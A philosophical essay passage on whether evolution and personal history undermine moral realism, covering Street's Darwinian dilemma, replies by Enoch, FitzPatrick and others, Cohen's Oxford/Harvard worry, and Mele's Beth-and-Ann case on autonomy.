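Even if evolution can't establish what has worth, it might give us reason to doubt that we can recognise worth. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) used this doubt to argue against realism, the view that some things have worth independently of everyone's attitudes. A realist thinks cruelty would be bad even if everyone approved of it and would still approve after any amount of reflection. Railton isn't a realist in this sense. On his view, Lonnie can be wrong to want milk, but what is good for Lonnie still depends on what he would want himself to want if he knew more.

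Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If some things have worth independently of our attitudes, then either that influence was connected with their worth or it wasn't.
3. If it wasn't, our values match real worth only by an incredible coincidence, and most of them are probably mistaken.
4. If it was, selection must have favoured ancestors who could perceive what had worth.
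5. But there is a better scientific explanation of why selection favoured the values we have.
6. So realists must accept either that most of our values are probably mistaken or that a poor scientific explanation is true.
7. Neither is acceptable, so we should give up realism.

To support the first premise, Street lists judgements that people make in very different societies, such as that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a favour. She then reverses them. Creatures who thought a favour was a reason to harm whoever did it, or who put strangers' children before their own, would have left few descendants. People don't commonly make the reversed judgements, and it would count against her if they did.

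She thinks selection acted on simpler inclinations, such as the pull a chimpanzee seems to feel towards helping one that has groomed it, and that human judgements grew out of these with the help of culture and reflection. She doesn't claim that genes specify the judgements themselves, so her premise is compatible with Turner's doubts about genes and concepts. If we had evolved more like lions, she suggests, we might see little wrong with a male killing infants he hadn't fathered. She calls her evolutionary picture speculative and her conclusions conditional on it. As the dispute over the incest taboo shows, evidence that a feeling evolved can be much stronger than evidence that it shaped a moral judgement.

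A realist might say that natural selection shaped our values independently of their worth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might land there, but you have no reason to expect it. The realist may answer that people can steer by reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street replies that we can examine a value only by relying on other values. Mara might decide that favouring her own child is wrong because it is unfair, but her concern for fairness also has an evolutionary history. If selection distorted all our values, the ones we use to correct the rest would be distorted too.

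The realist may instead say that selection favoured people who could perceive worth, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street thinks this is the more natural reply but a poor explanation. Noticing a fire helps because the fire can burn you, but it is much harder to see how noticing worth would help if worth has no effects of its own. She proposes that selection favoured certain judgements because they linked people's circumstances to useful behaviour. Parents who thought they ought to feed their children fed them, and the children lived. The link would have worked just as well whether the judgement was true, false or neither, just as the reflex that pulls a hand back from a hot stove works without any judgement.

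This alternative also explains cases that are hard for the realist to explain. People readily think that outsiders deserve less than members of their own group. Those who thought so probably gave more help to relatives and to people likely to return it, which would explain why the tendency spread. A realist who rejects the judgement can't say that it spread because it was true.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the realist's explanation by arguing that the three main objections to it are all flawed. This explanation is easier to defend if worth consists in ordinary facts, such as who is hungry and who is safe, because our ancestors could have noticed those. Street replies that we still have to work out *which* ordinary facts make a thing good, and that we can do so only by consulting the values that selection has influenced.

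### Survival as a modest good

David Enoch looked for a way between these options. As the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) restates the problem, he had to explain how our moral beliefs could match truths that cause nothing and don't depend on our judgements. Two clocks can agree without affecting each other if the same person set them both, and *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (Enoch, 2010) proposes a similar explanation for this match. Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, because selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing whatever helped them survive, many of the things they valued really were good, although they never perceived any worth. Later generations could reason from this starting point and correct some of its mistakes.

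Enoch's reply relies on the claim that survival is somewhat good, which is one of the values whose reliability is in doubt. Street has since objected that such replies assume what they need to show. Enoch seems to be checking our values against one of those same values, like the man Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

Enoch can reasonably reply that we also rely on our eyes when we study how eyes work, and that no account of human knowledge can start from nothing. But testing our eyesight can reveal errors, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight, whereas Enoch's procedure would have approved whatever values we started with. Philosophers descended from something like lions could begin with the premise that killing a rival's infants is somewhat good, and conclude that evolution had set them on the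 right path. Enoch has shown that if our values are roughly right, this needn't be a miracle, but he hasn't given someone who doubts that they are right any new reason to believe it.

Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that realists don't need to remove that doubt. He considers the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If it is true, evolution has led us to many correct values, because it made us enjoy much of what we came to value. If it is false, most of our values are probably mistaken, and realists should admit it. He concludes that, either way, evolution gives realists no new reason for doubt. Even if he is right, realists usually want to say they know which case we are in.

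### Reasoning that goes beyond its beginnings

William FitzPatrick questions how much evolution explains, since people may reach some moral judgements by reasoning, as they reach conclusions in physics. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the belief that we should relieve the suffering of distant strangers, which people may hold partly because they have grasped that pointless suffering is bad. A scientist who claims that evolution and brain activity account for nearly all moral behaviour has ruled out this possibility without arguing against it.

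Street considered a proposal of this kind and replied that perceiving worth would take a highly specialised ability, which is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen as an accidental by-product. FitzPatrick can deny that any special ability is involved, since we use the same intelligence for physics, law and ethics.

Her point about contaminated tools is harder for him to answer, because intelligence needs something to reason from. Physicists can start with bad assumptions and drop them when an experiment contradicts them. Felis observes that in ethics, people can compare their beliefs about how the world ought to be with other people's, but they can't collect experiences of the world *as it ought to be*. Mathematics might be a better comparison for FitzPatrick, since mathematicians don't rely on experiments either. But they usually agree about whether a proof works, while people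 who have thought carefully about ethics for years still disagree about basic questions.

The abolition of slavery is the sort of change FitzPatrick has in mind, and it would be strange to explain it without mentioning arguments. But the example doesn't decide between his view and Street's, because she also gives reflection a large part in explaining what people value. She can say that opponents of slavery made their values more coherent without supposing that they discovered a fact independent of all their values.

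### Caring equally about everyone

In "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept that evolution casts doubt on many values, including the extra weight people give to themselves and their families. They make an exception for the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that any one person's good matters as much as any other's. Natural selection would hardly have favoured a mother who cared no more for her own baby than for a stranger's. Since evolution doesn't explain why careful thinkers accept the principle, de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that people recognise its truth by reasoning.

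Suppose Helen left her savings for the sea wall because she accepted this principle. One difficulty is that her acceptance might have a different explanation. Sympathy that evolved among neighbours, a dislike of arbitrary exceptions and the teaching of people she admired may together have led her to the principle. The philosopher Guy Kahane raised a deeper difficulty. Impartiality requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To decide that the wall is worth building, Helen must also believe that it is bad to drown or lose one's home, and evolution can easily explain that belief. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, she can still be impartial, but she no longer knows what to do for people.

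De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that whenever we are in pain, we know from the experience itself that pain is bad, so nobody has to infer it.

Street had anticipated the appeal to pain. She asks whether disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain. If it isn't, a man with a broken leg could take a drug that made him enjoy the same sensation. It is hard to believe that the sensation itself would still give him a reason to stop it, though he would have other reasons to let the leg heal. Some patients do report, after certain drugs or operations, that they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If disliking a sensation is part of what makes it a pain, then pain is bad at least partly because of how we respond to it, and its badness isn't independent of all our attitudes.

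A realist can accept much of this. Someone who believes he deserves his headache, and that it is therefore good, still hates how it feels. The headache could be bad for him because he hates it, whatever he or anyone else *judges* about it. If realism requires only that worth be independent of people's judgements, pain is a good example for the realist. But then pain is bad because creatures mind it, which is not far from Street's own position.

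### Worth that depends on what we value

Street thinks that valuing came before worth. Before there was life, nothing was valuable. Then some creatures began to value things, and those that valued their own survival and their young tended to last. In the version she uses as an illustration, what a person has reason to do depends on which of that person's values would remain after testing them all against one another and against the facts (reflective equilibrium). On this view, it is no coincidence that we value much of what has worth, because worth depends on what we value.

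On this view, people can still be wrong. A man who thinks foreigners deserve less than his neighbours is mistaken if that opinion wouldn't survive comparison with everything else he cares about. The view is harder to accept in the case of an emperor who enjoys torture, knows all the facts, and has no value that counts against it. Street has accepted that such a person would be making no mistake about what he has reason to do, though we can still oppose him because of our own values. Many people think that this leaves out something important, and this objection is the main reason realism survives her argument.

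*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard course, sets out another common objection to Street's argument, which is that it would equally show that what we have reason to *believe* depends on our attitudes. It seems incredible that fossils support the theory of evolution only because of something about us. Street thinks her argument probably does extend this far. Someone who finds that impossible to accept has some reason to suspect a flaw in the argument, even before locating it.

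### Oxford and Harvard

Street recognised that her argument applies to causes other than evolution. Any cause would do if it had influenced enough of our values and scientists could explain its influence without assuming that those values were correct. Mara may therefore worry about her childhood too, because if her father had loved chess, she might now value a well-played endgame above anything else.

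The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a worry of this kind about himself in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). As a graduate student at Oxford, he learned to distinguish truths that depend only on the meanings of words, such as "bachelors are unmarried", from truths that depend on how the world is. W. V. Quine, at Harvard, had attacked this distinction. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, while those who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted it. He might well have gone to Harvard, and he suspected that he would then have rejected it too. But having studied at Oxford is not an argument for the distinction. This disturbed him, but he kept believing in the distinction because the arguments for it still seemed good to him.

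Cohen should be troubled that his education might have convinced him even if the distinction was unsound, and that equally able people, who knew the arguments, had come to the opposite conclusion. The mere fact that his belief has a cause shouldn't trouble him, since every belief has one. Chemists accept the ring structure of benzene, even though August Kekulé said that it came to him while he was dozing by the fire, because they had other ways to test it.

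This is a smaller problem than Street's, because Cohen still has plenty to check his belief against. He can reread Quine, argue with friends from Harvard, and ask what philosophers who studied at neither place think. Mara can likewise compare herself with Irene, who loves the violin as much as Mara does even though no parent ever smiled at Irene for playing it. She can also talk to people who gave up music and don't miss it. If all her standards came from one closed community that had taught her to distrust outsiders, her position would be much more like the one Street describes.

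Personal history has a narrower range than evolution, but within that range it can be the more serious threat, because we can meet people whose different histories gave them different convictions. We can only imagine philosophers descended from lions, but Cohen knew people from Harvard. Mara can probably find someone in her town who took up chess to please a parent and now feels about it exactly as she feels about the violin.

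### Causes that help people see reasons

The hypnotised participants who felt disgust at a word, and then thought slightly worse of an innocent student, were responding to something unrelated to the student's behaviour. By contrast, a medical student learning to read X-rays sees only grey smudges at first, but after a few hundred images with a good teacher, she sees a tumour. She believes it is there because she went to medical school, but that doesn't discredit her belief, since her training has made her sensitive to tumours and she wouldn't report this one if it weren't there.

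It is therefore useful to ask whether a value's history made the person more responsive to features that could count as reasons. Only part of Mara's history did this. Her father would have smiled at a clumsy tune or a clever chess move, so she learned nothing about music from his smiles. Her teacher showed her how to hear that she was rushing a phrase, and why a plain melody can be harder to play well than a fast one. She can point to such things when she says now that playing is worth the trouble. Her father's smiles explain why she was in the room to learn them. Her attachment to the old violin is different, because the reason she gives for it is her father's connection with the instrument.

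The comparison with X-rays is imperfect, because a surgeon can operate to check whether the tumour is there, and no similar check exists for the worth of a sonata. The lack of a check matters because a bad education can also feel like learning to see. A boy whose parents teach him that a certain people are dishonest will begin to notice shifty glances and short change wherever he meets them, and each example will seem to him like a discovery.

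Some differences can help tell the two cases apart. The boy could check the factual claims behind his lesson by counting how often other shopkeepers give the wrong change, though his parents would probably discourage him. A good musical education makes its students harder to please, and Mara may have learned enough to find some of her father's favourite pieces dull. She can also point out what she hears to people with quite different histories, who may come to agree. None of this proves that music has worth, since a whole tradition can share a mistake, but it gives her more evidence than her love of it alone.

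Cohen's education was of both kinds. His teachers gave him real arguments and taught him to follow them. But Quine's students also got real arguments, and the two groups can't both be right. A young person who hears one side at length from people she admires may learn good reasons for it and still miss better reasons for the other.

### Beth, Ann and the dean

A value's history can also raise doubts about whether it is really a person's own, even if nobody doubts that its object is worth valuing. Alfred Mele gives the best-known example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are gifted philosophers. Ann works extraordinarily hard because, after years of reflection, she cares about philosophy more than anything else. Beth is more easy-going, with many other interests. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he hires psychologists who secretly brainwash her. They remove the values that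 compete with philosophy and give her values like Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work all day. She has no idea what happened, and on reflection she wholeheartedly approves of her new values.

Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in living by these values and Beth is not. Since the two women are now alike in every way that seems relevant, he concludes that autonomy depends partly on a person's past.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that what matters is whether a person now identifies with what moves her, not how she came to do so. His supporters have a good explanation for why Beth's case disturbs us, which is that the dean has done her a terrible wrong. We can say so without denying that she now cares about philosophy. If a bolt of lightning had caused the same change, her friends would be astonished and might miss the old Beth, but it would sound odd to tell her, year after year, that her love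 of philosophy wasn't really her own.

The psychologists gave Beth her approval along with her values, so her approval is not independent evidence that the values are hers. The day before, she would have been horrified at the prospect of having them, and nothing she had learned since then gave her a reason to change her mind.

Mele's critics ask how anyone passes his test, since children also acquire values before they can judge them. Mara started to play at six, without weighing music against football. Mele can answer that the psychologists *bypassed* Beth's existing ability to assess and revise her values. Six-year-old Mara had much less of that ability to bypass, and her upbringing left her able to reconsider later. Her brother had the same lessons and now plays only at family gatherings. Mele is chiefly concerned with implanted values that a person can't shed, so a child whose parents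 made it impossible for her ever to question their faith might be closer to Beth than to Mara.

John Christman, who also thinks that history matters, suggests asking how a person would feel about the process that shaped her values if she knew about it. If Mara hears about her father's smiles and the psychology of reward, she will probably laugh and go back to practising. Beth might be appalled to learn what the dean did, and want her old life back. But sufficiently thorough brainwashers could make sure that she wasn't appalled, and Christman's test would then fail to detect what they had done.

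It may be better to say that a person can come to own a value gradually. On the morning after the procedure, Beth has had no chance to test her new values. But if, ten years later, she has learned what happened, taken a long break from philosophy, quarrelled with old friends about how she lives, and returned to the work each time because it seemed worth it, it would be stubborn to insist that the values still belong to Ann or the dean. This result fits Frankfurt's view, but it also gives some support to the view that history matters, because those ten years are part of Beth's history. Whether philosophy deserves so much of a life is a separate question, and Beth can use any argument about it that Ann can.
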